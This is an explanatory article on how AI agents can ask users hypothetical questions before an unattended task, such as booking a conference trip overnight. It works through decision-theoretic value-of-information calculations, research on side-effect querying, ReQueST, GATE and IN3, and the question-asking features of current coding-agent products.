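# Asking users hypothetical questions before an AI agent starts a task

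## What asking in advance involves

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model connected to tools, that carries out a task by choosing its own steps. It can search the web, fill in forms, edit files or pay for things, and it may work for hours while the user does something else. Eventually it meets a situation its instructions don't cover. It can fill some of these gaps by looking up a fact. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes others as "questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle". The user may be unavailable when these questions come up.

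When an agent asks in advance, it describes situations it may meet and asks the user, before they leave, what it should do in each. It acts on the answers later. The questions are hypothetical because the situations have not arisen and may never arise.

### The steps, and an example

Suppose a researcher asks an agent in the evening to book her conference trip by morning, with a return flight and three hotel nights for at most $1,200 in total. The cheapest flight may bring the total to $1,290. The airline may offer a free middle seat or an aisle seat for $35. The hotel's site may require a passport number. Each of these is a circumstance, meaning a situation that may arise during the task in which the user's preference could change what the agent should do. A slow web page is not a circumstance, because the researcher's preferences don't affect how the agent should handle it.

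The agent first predicts what situations may arise, which takes some knowledge of how people book trips and where bookings go wrong. It then asks the researcher about some of them, such as whether it may go over $1,200 if nothing fits within that budget, and by how much. She answers that $100 over is fine. The agent records this in a preference profile, its stored record of what it knows or infers about her preferences. During the night it will probably also meet unasked situations, which are circumstances that no question covered. For example, the only fare that keeps the total under $1,200 may be non-refundable, while a refundable one would bring the total to $1,290. The agent has to infer from her earlier answer whether someone who would overspend by $90 to get to the conference at all would also want to overspend by $90 for the right to cancel. It then books, holds off, or leaves the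 matter for the morning.

Any of these steps can fail on its own. The agent may never think of the passport, or may ask about it so vaguely that the answer is no use. It may record the researcher's "$100 over is fine" as "she is relaxed about money" and upgrade the hotel. The researcher may also be wrong about what she will want once she sees the bill.

### Utility, beliefs and the default action

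In decision theory, utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the user's own standards. The agent cannot observe this number, so it works with probabilities for what the user wants. These are called the prior before the agent hears an answer and the posterior afterwards.

Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023), in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, use about the simplest version there is. A user (played by GPT-4 in their experiment) wants one product out of ten. Getting it has a utility of 1, getting any other a utility of 0. The prior gives each product a probability of one in ten. The agent asks a yes/no question, and a language model then judges which products are consistent with the answer. The agent drops the rest and spreads its probability evenly over the survivors, so if four products fit, each now stands at one in four. In symbols,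 after questions q₁ to qₘ and answers a₁ to aₘ, the posterior for product x is

p(x | answers) ∝ p(a₁ | x, q₁) × … × p(aₘ | x, qₘ)

where each factor is 1 if the answer fits the product and 0 if it does not.

People's answers are rarely that clean. Perrault and Boutilier (2019), in *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems*, let the user's response depend on her true utility with some random error, so that an answer shifts the agent's beliefs without fixing them. Some invented figures for the conference trip show what difference this makes. The agent must either book at $1,290 or leave the trip unbooked. It thinks it 70% likely that the researcher's limit is soft, in which case booking is worth 10 to her. It thinks it 30% likely that the limit is hard (her grant, say, reimburses nothing if the total exceeds the cap), in which case booking is worth −30.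 Leaving the trip unbooked is worth 0 either way. The expected utility of booking is

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2

so the agent should not book.

Now suppose the agent asks her the evening before whether a total slightly above $1,200 would be acceptable, and that people answer such questions correctly nine times in ten. If she says yes, the probability of a soft limit rises to 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.03), or about 95%. The expected utility of booking rises to about +8, so the agent should book. If she says no, the probability of a soft limit falls to about 21%, and the agent doesn't book the trip, just as it wouldn't have without asking.

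An agent's default action is what it would do without an answer. Here, it would leave the trip unbooked. Perrault and Boutilier show that a risk-neutral agent that cannot ask questions does best by treating the average utility of each outcome under its prior as the true utility. This calculation gave the −2. Agents in everyday use seldom calculate this, and their default action is whatever the model happens to do or whatever its instructions prescribe.

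Questions also burden the user. Perrault and Boutilier count the mental effort of answering, the communication, the interruption and the delay; without these burdens, the agent could ask the user to specify her entire utility function. Questions can also reduce privacy. An agent that asks for a passport number at bedtime obtains a sensitive fact that no site may need. Asking whether it may enter the number if a site requires it discloses much less. A question is worth asking only if some answer would change the agent's default action and the resulting improvement, called the value of information, outweighs the burden of asking.

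### Clarifying, seeking approval and learning from past behaviour

Agents already have other ways to find out what a user wants. The most common is to ask what the request means, such as which conference the user is attending or whether she wants to arrive the night before. The agent needs these answers before it can sensibly begin, whatever happens overnight. *Spring AI Agentic Patterns (Part 2)* (Tzolov, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose user wants to know which EU country to visit next, and which asks in return about interests, season and budget. Such questions establish the user's goal, but not what she would give up if she can't have everything she asked for. A budget of $1,200, for example, doesn't settle what the agent should do if the total comes to $1,290. The two kinds of question can overlap, since "Is $1,200 a hard limit?" both clarifies the request and covers a possible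 circumstance.

An agent can also wait until it is about to act and then ask for approval. The user judges a real fare on a real date instead of imagining one, which is a considerable advantage. Developers who build on Anthropic's agent software can let users change the proposed action, explain a refusal, or approve the action along with all matching future ones. But an approval prompt is about the proposed action, so if the user rejects the $1,290 booking without comment, the agent does not learn whether she would have accepted one at $1,230. She also has to be awake to give approval.

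Approval also becomes less effective on long tasks. Anthropic says that when a task takes dozens of actions, users sometimes stop paying attention to the prompts. Many eventually turn them off. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, use full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and that the share exceeds 40% by 750 sessions. Part of this increase may only reflect users adjusting a default setting that requires approval for every action. These users don't necessarily stop supervising, since experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, though they have to be watching to do so.

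Learning from past behaviour takes no effort from the user. If the researcher has paid for an aisle seat on each of her last dozen flights, the agent hardly needs to ask. Economists call this revealed preference, the idea that a person's choices show what she values. But the method needs a record of choices, and Perrault and Boutilier describe a gap in such records that more data of the same kind would not fill. In their example, household electricity prices vary over the day and may drop at night, when the person who pays the bill is asleep and cannot use the cheap hours. An agent could use them by heating or cooling the house at the right moment. Yet her thermostat history shows no response to night prices, and an agent that learned only from this history might conclude that she does not care about them, when she simply had no way to act on them before the agent arrived.

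The same problem arises with overnight booking. An airline may release a few cheap seats at three in the morning, with a long layover, and sell them within twenty minutes. The agent cannot infer from the researcher's past bookings whether she would accept the layover for the saving, because she has always been asleep when such seats were on sale. It could ask her beforehand, which is the remedy Perrault and Boutilier name for such cases. But they note that a question asked outside the situation it describes takes effort to answer and may get an inaccurate reply, and they go on to build a model that addresses this weakness.

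### How current products put questions to users

Coding agents have some of the most developed tools for asking users questions. In Claude Code, the model can call a tool named AskUserQuestion, which presents one to four multiple-choice questions with two to four options each. Anthropic distinguishes these questions from requests for permission to run a command or delete a file, though both pause the agent until the user responds. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) describes two earlier versions of the tool. One attached the questions to a finished plan, which confused the model because the user's answers might contradict the plan. The other relied on the model to write its questions in a fixed text format, and failed because the model did not keep to the format.

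Agents ask most of these questions in planning modes, where they study the task and propose a plan before changing anything. GitHub (2026) added such a mode to Copilot CLI, its command-line agent, along with a tool for checking assumptions about scope and getting the user's views on design decisions. OpenAI's *Best practices* for Codex, its coding agent, recommends a similar mode and suggests that users with only a rough idea have the agent interview them first.

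For large jobs, GitHub advises people to work out a plan with Copilot, choose "Accept plan and build on autopilot", and leave it running. As with asking in advance, the user talks to the agent first and then leaves. But a plan normally lists what the agent will do if events go as expected. The researcher could approve "book flight, then hotel, total under $1,200" without either side having considered a total of $1,290. A plan would amount to asking in advance if it had branches for different outcomes and the user agreed to each one. GitHub warns that autopilot may struggle with work that needs "nuanced judgment calls along the way".

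If the trip-booking agent had a question at two in the morning, Claude Code would wait for the researcher to wake up. She could instead have set a time limit of 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes, after which, according to Anthropic, the agent continues with whatever options she had already selected. Even the mode that skips permission checks does not approve the question tool automatically. Warp, which makes a terminal with a built-in agent, lets users choose in *Agent questions* whether the agent never asks, always asks, or asks unless automatic approval is on. When Warp skips a question, the agent uses its best judgment. Copilot has one option that removes permission requests but keeps clarifying questions, and another, --no-ask-user, that suppresses the questions so that the agent decides alone.

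Choosing among these settings mostly means choosing between letting a job stall and letting the agent take its default action. In July 2026 Anthropic made question dialogs wait indefinitely again, after an earlier change had let them expire by default. Thariq Shihipar, who maintains the tool, explained on the forum Hacker News that questions had been unexpectedly blocking long-running jobs. He added that he had not designed the tool as a safety gate, but that some users had come to rely on it as one.

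*Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026), an independent account of test versions of Codex, describes a newer design that eases the dilemma a little by keeping questions pending while the agent does other work. The booking agent could compare hotels in the meantime, but it would still need the user's answer before booking the flight. For fully automated runs, the same account suggests instructing the agent to adopt "the most conservative interpretation" of anything ambiguous and leave a note about it. The agent then asks nothing, because the user has already chosen a default action and written it down.

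Hypothetical questions are hard to find in any of this. The makers' examples are about which database to use, which platforms an app should run on, or how far a feature should extend, all things the agent needs to know to start or take its next step. Usage data show a similar pattern. Anthropic had its model classify why Claude Code stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. It stopped 35% of the time to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, 12% to obtain missing credentials or access, and 11% to get approval. None of these reasons is about something that might happen after the user has gone, although choices between approaches could include some questions about later circumstances, which the classification does not count separately. The interview that OpenAI recommends perhaps comes closest,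 since the user can tell Codex to challenge her assumptions, which might include that the flight will fit the budget.

A card with four options can hold a hypothetical question such as "If the total comes to more than $1,200, should I book up to $1,300, book only the flight, or wait until morning?" To ask it, the agent would first have to anticipate that situation.

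## Writing questions about circumstances the agent may meet

An agent can find situations to ask about by working through a model of the task, by simulating its own behaviour, or by prompting a language model for awkward cases. These methods need very different inputs and tend to miss different situations. Each can produce more questions than a user will want to answer, so the agent has to rank them.

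### Working from a model of the task

An agent may change things the user never mentioned while pursuing its goal. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) studies how an agent can ask about these side effects before it settles on a plan. In the paper's example, a user wants a robot to turn off a switch in an office. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet and would dirty it. Boxes block another route. The robot could move them, but they may contain something fragile, and only the user knows what is inside. A longer route goes around the boxes, but the robot would still have to open a closed door.

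The robot begins with a complete model of the task, which specifies the possible actions and their effects and costs. The model describes the world as a list of features, such as the state of the carpet or the position of a box. The robot knows that it may change some features freely, including its own location, and that it must leave others alone. It doesn't know how the user feels about the rest, and it leaves them unchanged unless she says it may change them.

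To find out which of these unknown features deserve a question, the robot first supposes that the user would permit everything, and works out its best plan. This plan crosses the carpet, so the carpet matters. The robot then supposes that the carpet is off limits and plans again. Its best plan is now to move the first box and open the door, so both of those matter too. If the first box is also off limits, the robot would move the second box, and if both are, it would take the long way round. In symbols, let U be the set of unknown features, and let π(F) be the best plan if the user forbids the features in F and permits the rest of U. The features worth asking about are

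R = the union of changed(π(F)) over all F ⊆ U

where changed(π(F)) is the set of unknown features that the plan alters. The office also contains a third box and another closed door, but neither belongs to R. Whatever the user says about the other features, the robot would never have a reason to touch them.

The result is a short list of yes-or-no questions, such as "May I get the carpet dirty?" and "May I move this box?" Zhang and colleagues prove that their search finds every relevant feature if the model is right. Each relevant feature can double the number of plans to compute, although shortcuts often help. The office has four relevant features, which give 16 combinations of permissions, and the algorithm can skip 11 of them. All the experiments used small simulated grids and no human users.

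The same reasoning applies to the conference trip. Suppose the cheapest itinerary requires the agent to open an airline account in the researcher's name. If she would object to that, the agent can book the next cheapest through a travel site that requires her passport number. If she would object to both, it can pay $40 more elsewhere. The account and the passport number are therefore worth asking about, but her frequent-flyer points are not if no good plan would spend them.

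Some permissions come with conditions. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a door that the robot may open if it closes the door before finishing. The equivalent question for the trip is "May I book a refundable ticket now and cancel it if I find a better one?" A researcher might agree to this but still not let the agent buy a ticket outright.

The 2018 method assumes that the robot already has one acceptable plan and is looking for a better one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), by the same researchers, drops this assumption. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it either finds an acceptable plan or proves that there isn't one. If every route crosses the carpet or goes through a particular door, a user who allows neither has ruled out the task. If she learns this before she leaves, she can still relax a condition or cancel the task.

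The robot can only ask about features in its model, which is an obvious weakness. Zhang and colleagues take the list of features as given and assume the user understands it. If nobody has listed whether a fare is refundable, the agent will not ask about refunds. They also assume features stay as they are unless the robot changes them. This excludes much of what can go wrong overnight, when fares rise and hotels fill up. A total of $1,290 is not a side effect of anything the agent did. To cover such events, the model would have to include changes in the world as well as the agent's actions.

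### Simulating behaviour for the user to judge

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method in which the agent invents things it might do and shows them to the user before it does any of them. The paper motivates the method with the trolley problem, in which a train driver can let the train run into several people or divert it into one. In most situations on a railway, someone who cares only about outcomes and someone who thinks it wrong to harm a person deliberately would want the same thing. Their answers differ only in the rare case where there are people on both tracks and more of them on the current one, so that is the most informative case to ask about.

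Suppose an agent is booking a trip for a researcher with a $1,200 budget and needs to find out whether that limit is hard or soft. The researcher would want the agent to book at a total of $1,100 in either case, so the agent should ask about a total above $1,200.

ReQueST first learns to predict what follows each action, using recordings of random behaviour in a training environment. It also gets a few demonstrations of the task, which need not be good. It then composes trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, and the user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Several neural networks learn to predict these labels. The cycle repeats until the user is satisfied. The output is a reward model, a function that scores behaviour as the user would, which the agent uses to plan.

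Ideally, the agent would show her the trajectories with the highest value of information. Reddy and colleagues cannot calculate this value for realistic tasks, so they use four substitutes and generate separate trajectories for each. The examples from the trip are invented.

- **Uncertainty.** The agent looks for behaviour on which its networks disagree most, such as booking at $1,290.
- **High predicted reward.** It shows what it currently takes to be excellent behaviour, such as a $700 trip with a night on an airport bench. If the user dislikes it, she has caught a mistake that the agent would otherwise have acted on.
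- **Low predicted reward.** It shows what it takes to be terrible, such as a non-refundable ticket for the wrong week. The user can confirm this, which gives the reward model examples of serious errors that ordinary experience seldom supplies.
- **Novelty.** It looks for behaviour unlike anything she has labelled, such as taking a night train.

For each criterion, the agent searches for the trajectory τ that maximises

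J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J(τ) is the score on that criterion and p(τ) is how likely the trajectory is according to the learned model of the environment. The constant λ controls how realistic the trajectory has to be. If it is zero, the agent can show the user things that could never happen.

In the best-known result, an agent must reach a goal on a two-dimensional map without entering a trap. It starts in the lower left corner during training, far from the trap, but in the test it starts in the upper right and must get around the trap. In two comparison methods, the questions covered only places the agent had reached in training. These methods learned to recognise none of the unsafe states, and their agents ended up in the trap 75% of the time. ReQueST learned to recognise 100% of the unsafe states without visiting any of them while collecting labels, and its agent never entered the trap.

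This result is less impressive than it sounds, since Reddy and colleagues built the task as a sanity check that their method ought to pass. They set λ to zero, so the agent could ask about any point on the map, including points it could not have reached from its starting position. When they tested the methods from the original starting position, ReQueST did about as well as the comparison methods or worse. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that imagined situations are worth asking about when the real task will differ from the agent's past experience.

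How realistic the situations should be depends on the task. Unrealistic questions were essential on the map. In a car-racing video game, realistic questions worked best, and even with a high λ, the search produced trajectories that made no sense to a viewer until the researchers constrained it further. The usefulness of the four criteria also varied by task. Removing the low-reward trajectories hurt results most in the racing game, where the car seldom left the road unless the agent looked for such cases. On the map, only removing the uncertain trajectories hurt results.

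The "users" in all of these experiments were programs that knew the correct labels. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) reports a later test of ReQueST with feedback from people. The agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as agents typically do when they learn by trial and error. The researchers expected some tasks to need more accurate models of the environment than they had.

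That requirement is the main obstacle to using ReQueST for something like booking a trip. The agent would need to predict how airlines, hotels and payment systems respond to its actions, which is much harder than predicting where a dot moves on a map. The user must also be able to judge what she sees. Reddy and colleagues doubt she could do this for very long tasks, such as managing a public transport system. A researcher can judge a finished itinerary at a glance, but probably not a recording of 200 clicks.

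### Prompting a language model

A language model can write questions about circumstances such as cancelled flights and hotel deposits from a short description of the task, without a list of features or a simulator, because its training data includes a great deal of text about them. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) reports the main experiment on this approach, which it calls generative active task elicitation, or GATE.

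They treat the problem as a balance between learning what the user wants and taking up her time. Let f be the judgments she would make herself, s the record of what she has told the model, and f̂(s) the judgments that the model predicts from this record. The aim is to minimise the average over users of

α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s))

where C(s) is the cost of producing the record, for example the number of words she types, and A is the distance between her judgments and the model's. The weights α and β express how much each matters. GATE does not actually optimise this formula. Li and colleagues gave everyone the same amount of time and compared how well the model could then predict their judgments.

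The procedure is simple. The researchers give a language model a description of the subject and the conversation so far, and tell it to write whichever question would reveal the most that it doesn't already know. Each new question should cover a different aspect. It should also be short and free of jargon. Because the model sees the earlier answers, this is adaptive questioning. The researchers tried three types of question:

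- Concrete cases for the user to judge, such as whether she would like to read an article called "The Art of Fusion Cuisine: Mixing Cultures and Flavors".
- Yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?"
- Open questions, such as which hobbies she enjoys in her free time, and why.

Of the experiment's 388 participants, 241 answered questions from GPT-4 for five minutes, 86 spent up to five minutes writing a description of their preferences, and 61 judged existing news articles. Everyone then judged test cases that had played no part in the questioning. Depending on their group, they said which of 16 articles they would read, in which of 28 scenarios it would be acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which of 54 strings looked like valid email addresses. GPT-4 predicted the answers from what each participant had told it. If it gave "yes" a probability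 of 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the participant said yes and 0.2 when they said no. The main measure was how much this score improved over the five minutes, so methods that learned quickly did better.

Open questions worked better than participants' own written descriptions for articles and email addresses, but for stealing bread the difference was not statistically significant. The email descriptions were a weak baseline, since GPT-4 did slightly worse with them than with no information at all. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", and later accepted one ending in ".edu". The advantage of open questions also shrank with time. By the end of the five minutes, GATE was still generally ahead, but often not by a statistically significant margin.

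The bread scenarios are perhaps the closest of the three to asking in advance, since people had to say what would be acceptable in a series of imagined situations. Questions brought no clear gain there, which is a little disappointing, but with only about 30 people per method, the experiment could have missed a modest gain.

Participants rated mental effort on a scale from 1 to 7, and generally found answering questions less demanding than writing a description, especially when the questions were concrete cases or yes-or-no questions. Those who wrote descriptions also tended to overestimate what they had covered. For articles, they rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. For stealing bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. This is good evidence for letting the agent raise situations itself, because the researcher may believe her instructions have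 covered everything.

Questions might also change people's preferences, in which case the model would be predicting opinions that it had helped to create. To check this, Li and colleagues compared, for each test case, the share of people who said yes after answering questions with the share who said yes after only writing a description. The two shares were about the same, which makes a large shift in one direction unlikely. The result doesn't rule out smaller effects, or changes that cancel out because questions make some people stricter and others more lenient.

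GATE mostly used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, which is far behind current models. The 2025 publication repeats some of the experiments with other models. Mixtral, an open model, did about as well as GPT-4 but tended to get stuck on one subject. After one participant mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction, Mixtral asked about little else for more than ten turns, despite an instruction to prefer breadth to depth. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked about running as preparation for disasters. GPT-4o, which the researchers used only to predict answers, had a different weakness. When a participant said that an address needn't have a period after the @ sign, GPT-4o wrongly inferred that he would reject "user@domain.edu", which he accepted.

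Later work has trained models to ask better questions. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes STaR-GATE, which teaches a model to seek more information when a task is ambiguous. *TO-GATE* (2025) penalises ineffective questions and achieved the best results so far on standard tests of preference elicitation. But its conversations came from GPT-4, and its users were simulated. Li and colleagues had found that simulated users showed fairly well which methods worked with people for articles and email addresses, but not for moral judgments. The results of TO-GATE may therefore not apply to questions about what an agent should be allowed to do.

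GATE also does not show how many important matters the model never raised. *Tell Me More!* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2024) measured this for ordinary clarifying questions, using IN3, a benchmark of agent tasks with missing details. In one task, to find the best yoga class in "my city", the city's name is essential and the meaning of "best" is less important. GPT-4 suggested the missing details, and human annotators revised them and graded their importance on three levels. The test set has 95 vague tasks, with an average of about 3.7 missing details each, and 13 clear ones.

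In conversations with human users, GPT-4 asked about 75% of the most important details, 63% of the moderately important ones and 38% of the least important. Mistral-Interact, a much smaller model the researchers trained for this purpose, asked about 72%, 67% and 28%. Mistral-Interact suggested possible answers for 84% of the details it asked about, compared with 40% for GPT-4, and users considered nearly all of these suggestions reasonable. Newer models would presumably score higher. The figures may be too high, though, because the annotators started from GPT-4's suggestions when listing the details, so any that GPT-4 overlooked were less likely to be included.

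IN3 covers gaps in the request but not events that might occur later. A model could score 100% by asking for the researcher's departure city, dates and budget, even if it never asked what to do if the flight sells out. An agent with a GATE-style prompt that only tells it to learn about her travel preferences could also miss that question. The prompt could instead tell the agent to draft a plan, find the points where it might fail, and ask about those where travellers would reasonably disagree. The agent could also borrow from Zhang and colleagues by working out what it would do if the researcher said no. None of these experiments tested such a combination.

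### Choosing the form of the question

The same circumstance can lead to quite different questions. In the table, the agent has noticed that the trip may cost more than $1,200.

| Form | Question to the researcher | What she reveals | What she has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete case | "The best trip I can find costs $1,290, leaves at 6 a.m. and is non-refundable. Should I book it?" | Her decision about this trip, but if she says no, not whether the price, the hour or the refund rule was the problem | Picture one trip and judge it |
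| Yes or no | "May I go over $1,200 if nothing fits?" | A general permission, without its limits | Say yes or no |
| Open | "What should I do if I can't find a flight and hotel for $1,200, and why?" | Her priorities and reasons, possibly including some that the agent had not considered | Think of the alternatives herself and put them into words |
| Trade-off | "Would you rather pay $1,290 for a ticket you can cancel, or stay under $1,200 with one you can't?" | Which of two things she would give up at these prices | Compare two options that each have a drawback |

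Li and colleagues' results suggest why an agent might want to use more than one form of question. Answers to open questions predicted judgments well, probably because a reason applies to more situations than a single verdict does. If the researcher says that her grant will refuse the whole claim when the total exceeds $1,200, the agent also knows what to do about a baggage fee. Concrete cases and yes-or-no questions took less effort. They can also reveal when a general statement is wrong, as with the participant who insisted on ".com" or "co.uk" until he saw an address ending in ".edu". An agent could start with an open question and then test its understanding on one or two specific trips, though these would still be imaginary.

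*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test of trade-off questions with human users. The online experiment involved 180 people and covered everyday decisions, including an overnight visit to New York. Half of the participants answered two questions before they saw the assistant's recommendation. Each question offered two options, each with a benefit and a drawback, and neither was the right answer. For example, one question about a smart lock was whether participants wanted to install it themselves or have someone else do it.

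GPT-5 wrote three candidate questions for each of 18 decisions, and two researchers rated all 54 and kept the best one for each decision. The results therefore apply to questions that people had selected, and an agent that writes its own before a task doesn't have that help. Zheng and colleagues compared asking with not asking, so their results don't show whether trade-off questions work better than other forms.

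People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including some that the researchers had altered to break an explicit requirement. They were more likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered than in other parts. The recommendation followed the preference they had just expressed, and they seem to have paid less attention to other problems with that part.

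This could matter when the researcher reads the agent's report in the morning. If the agent asked whether she preferred an aisle seat and then booked one, she may be less likely to notice that the flight lands after her talk. The agent could make the mistake easier to spot by listing her original requirements next to what it booked, including for the parts of the trip it asked about.

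## Choosing which questions to ask

An agent preparing to book the conference trip could draft thirty questions, but the researcher might have the patience for only three. The standard way to choose among them is to calculate each question's value of information and subtract the burden of asking it. Agents that lack the probabilities this requires can use other methods, which can lead to quite different questions.

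### The value of one question

Suppose the agent is considering a question about circumstance c. If c never arises, the agent never uses the answer. If c does arise, the agent can do what suits the answer instead of taking its default action. The net value of the question is

P(c) × (expected utility of the best action once the agent has the answer − expected utility of the default action) − question cost

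The agent doesn't know what the researcher will say, so it averages over her possible answers. Three invented cases show how the terms interact. Each question carries a penalty of 0.5, and for now her answers are always accurate.

There is a 30% chance that nothing fits within $1,200. Booking anyway is worth 10 if the researcher accepts the higher total, which the agent estimates is 60% likely, and −20 if she doesn't. Waiting until morning is worth 0. Without an answer, booking has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so the agent waits. With an answer, it books if she accepts and waits if she doesn't, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6. Asking has an expected net value of 0.3 × 6 − 0.5 = 1.3, so the agent should ask.

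There is a 95% chance that the agent will have to choose a seat, and it has no idea whether the user would pay for an aisle seat. A right guess is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so guessing is worth 0.5 on average and knowing is worth 1. After subtracting 0.5 for the burden of asking, the question has a net value of 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.025. Asking is therefore slightly worse than guessing, but it would be worthwhile if the agent could reuse the answer on later trips.

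In one example, there is a 2% chance that a site will demand a user's passport number. She is equally likely to be happy for the agent to enter it, which is worth 5, or to object strongly, which makes entering it worth −200. Declining is worth 0. Without an answer from her, the agent declines, because entering the number has an expected utility of −97.5. If the site does demand the number, having her answer raises the expected utility from 0 to 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Asking her beforehand lowers utility by 0.5 whether or not the site demands it, so the net value of the question is 0.02 × 2.5 − 0.5 = −0.45.

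The passport carries by far the greatest risk, but the agent already avoids that risk by declining, so the answer could add only a small convenience in a rare case. If the agent's habit were to fill in every field a site requires, the same question would have a net value of 0.02 × (2.5 + 97.5) − 0.5 = 1.5. Even then, nearly all of the benefit would come from abandoning the habit, which the agent could do without asking. A grave risk justifies a question mainly when the agent has no safe default, for example when the last flight will sell out by morning and both booking and waiting could cause her serious losses.

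Mistaken answers further weaken the case for asking about the passport. If people answer correctly nine times in ten, a yes still leaves a 10% chance that she would object, and entering the number has an expected utility of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 200 = −15.5. The agent should decline to enter it whatever she says, so the question has no value. At the same error rate, the fare question still has a net value of 0.88.

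The agent's probabilities are rough guesses, but they often don't have to be precise. If the researcher's answer is accurate, the fare question is worth asking whenever the chance of going over budget exceeds about 8%. If she also gives a reason, the agent may be able to apply it in other circumstances, but a calculation limited to the fare doesn't include that benefit.

### An early test in medicine

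*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes a system that chose questions this way for women deciding about prenatal tests. The tests can detect conditions such as Down's syndrome but raise the risk of miscarriage, so the best choice depends on how a woman weighs one outcome against the other. Doctors often applied the same rule to everyone, such as recommending a test to all women over 35.

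The system starts with a prior over a woman's preferences, based on those of other women, and finds the best plan under it. It then estimates how much she would lose on average if it stopped there. If the expected loss is small enough, it recommends the plan. Otherwise it asks the question with the highest value of information, updates its probabilities and plans again.

Its questions are standard gambles, a common tool for measuring utility. The woman chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble that gives the best possible outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. If she prefers the certain outcome, its utility to her is at least p, on a scale from 0 to 1. p can take infinitely many values, but Chajewska and colleagues prove that the most valuable question always uses one at which two plans are equally good. For the conference trip, if a refundable ticket costs $90 more, the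 agent should ask whether the right to cancel is worth $90 to the researcher. The agent would learn less about which ticket to buy by asking whether it is worth $40.

The researchers used the recorded preferences of 51 pregnant women, building the prior from four-fifths of the records and testing the system on the rest. Although the model had 108 possible outcomes, the system asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions under the looser of two stopping rules, depending on the mother's age. The average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on the utility scale, but the worst was 0.28. Under the stricter rule, it asked an average of 5.9 to 9 questions and lost an average of 0.015 or less. The answers came from the records, so the test didn't include women who misunderstood a gamble or changed their minds.

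### Information gain

Many systems choose questions by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about what the user wants. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the possibilities and p is the probability of each. An even choice between two possibilities has an entropy of one bit, and a certainty has none. Information gain is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy afterwards. It takes no account of what the agent will do with the answer.

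| Question | Chance of arising | Improvement if it arises | Net value | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May I go over budget? | 30% | 6 | 1.3 | 0.97 bits |
| Would you pay for an aisle seat? | 95% | 0.5 | −0.025 | 1 bit |
| May I enter your passport number? | 2% | 2.5 | −0.45 | 1 bit |

An agent that maximised information gain would ask about the seat or the passport first, because it is slightly more certain about the budget. If it weighted the gain by how likely each circumstance was to arise, it would drop the passport question but still rank the seat question (0.95 bits) above the budget question (0.29 bits), even though only the budget question is worth asking.

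Information gain works much better when the whole task is to identify what the user wants. In Piriyakulkij and colleagues' shopping experiment, only one of ten products was right. GPT-4 proposed eight yes-or-no questions at each turn, and the program chose the one with the highest expected information gain. Across 150 simulated shopping tasks, this method did better after three questions than ordinary prompting did after four.

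Value of information, if the agent looks only one question ahead, would have been little help there. Suppose a question divides the ten products into groups of a and b. After the answer, the agent guesses within the remaining group, so its chance of success is

(a/10) × (1/a) + (b/10) × (1/b) = 2/10

for any a and b that add up to ten. A question that singles out one product therefore seems just as good as one that splits them five and five. The even split is better because it makes the next questions more useful, and information gain reflects this (1 bit, compared with 0.47 for the uneven split). Booking a trip is different, since the agent doesn't need to know everything the researcher wants. It only needs to know enough to choose well among the options it finds.

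### Minimax regret

An agent working for someone new may have no prior it can trust. It can still use minimax regret, which requires only a list or range of preferences that the user might have. The regret of an action is how much worse it turns out than the best action for the preferences she really has. The agent considers the worst case for each action and chooses the action whose worst case is mildest:

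min over a of max over u of [max over a′ of U(a′, u) − U(a, u)]

Here a is the action the agent takes, u is a set of preferences the user might have, U is the resulting utility, and a′ is any alternative action.

When the fare is over budget, booking has a regret of 0 if the researcher accepts the total and 20 if she doesn't. Waiting has a regret of 10 if she would have accepted and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore waits, because waiting has a maximum regret of 10, compared with 20 for booking. If the agent asked her beforehand whether she would accept the total, her answer would reduce the maximum regret to 0.

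Minimax regret is less cautious than maximin, which chooses the action with the best worst outcome. Suppose booking is worth 30 if the user welcomes it and −5 if not, while waiting is worth 0. A maximin agent would wait to avoid any chance of −5, but an agent minimising regret would book, because waiting could forfeit 30 and booking could lose only 5.

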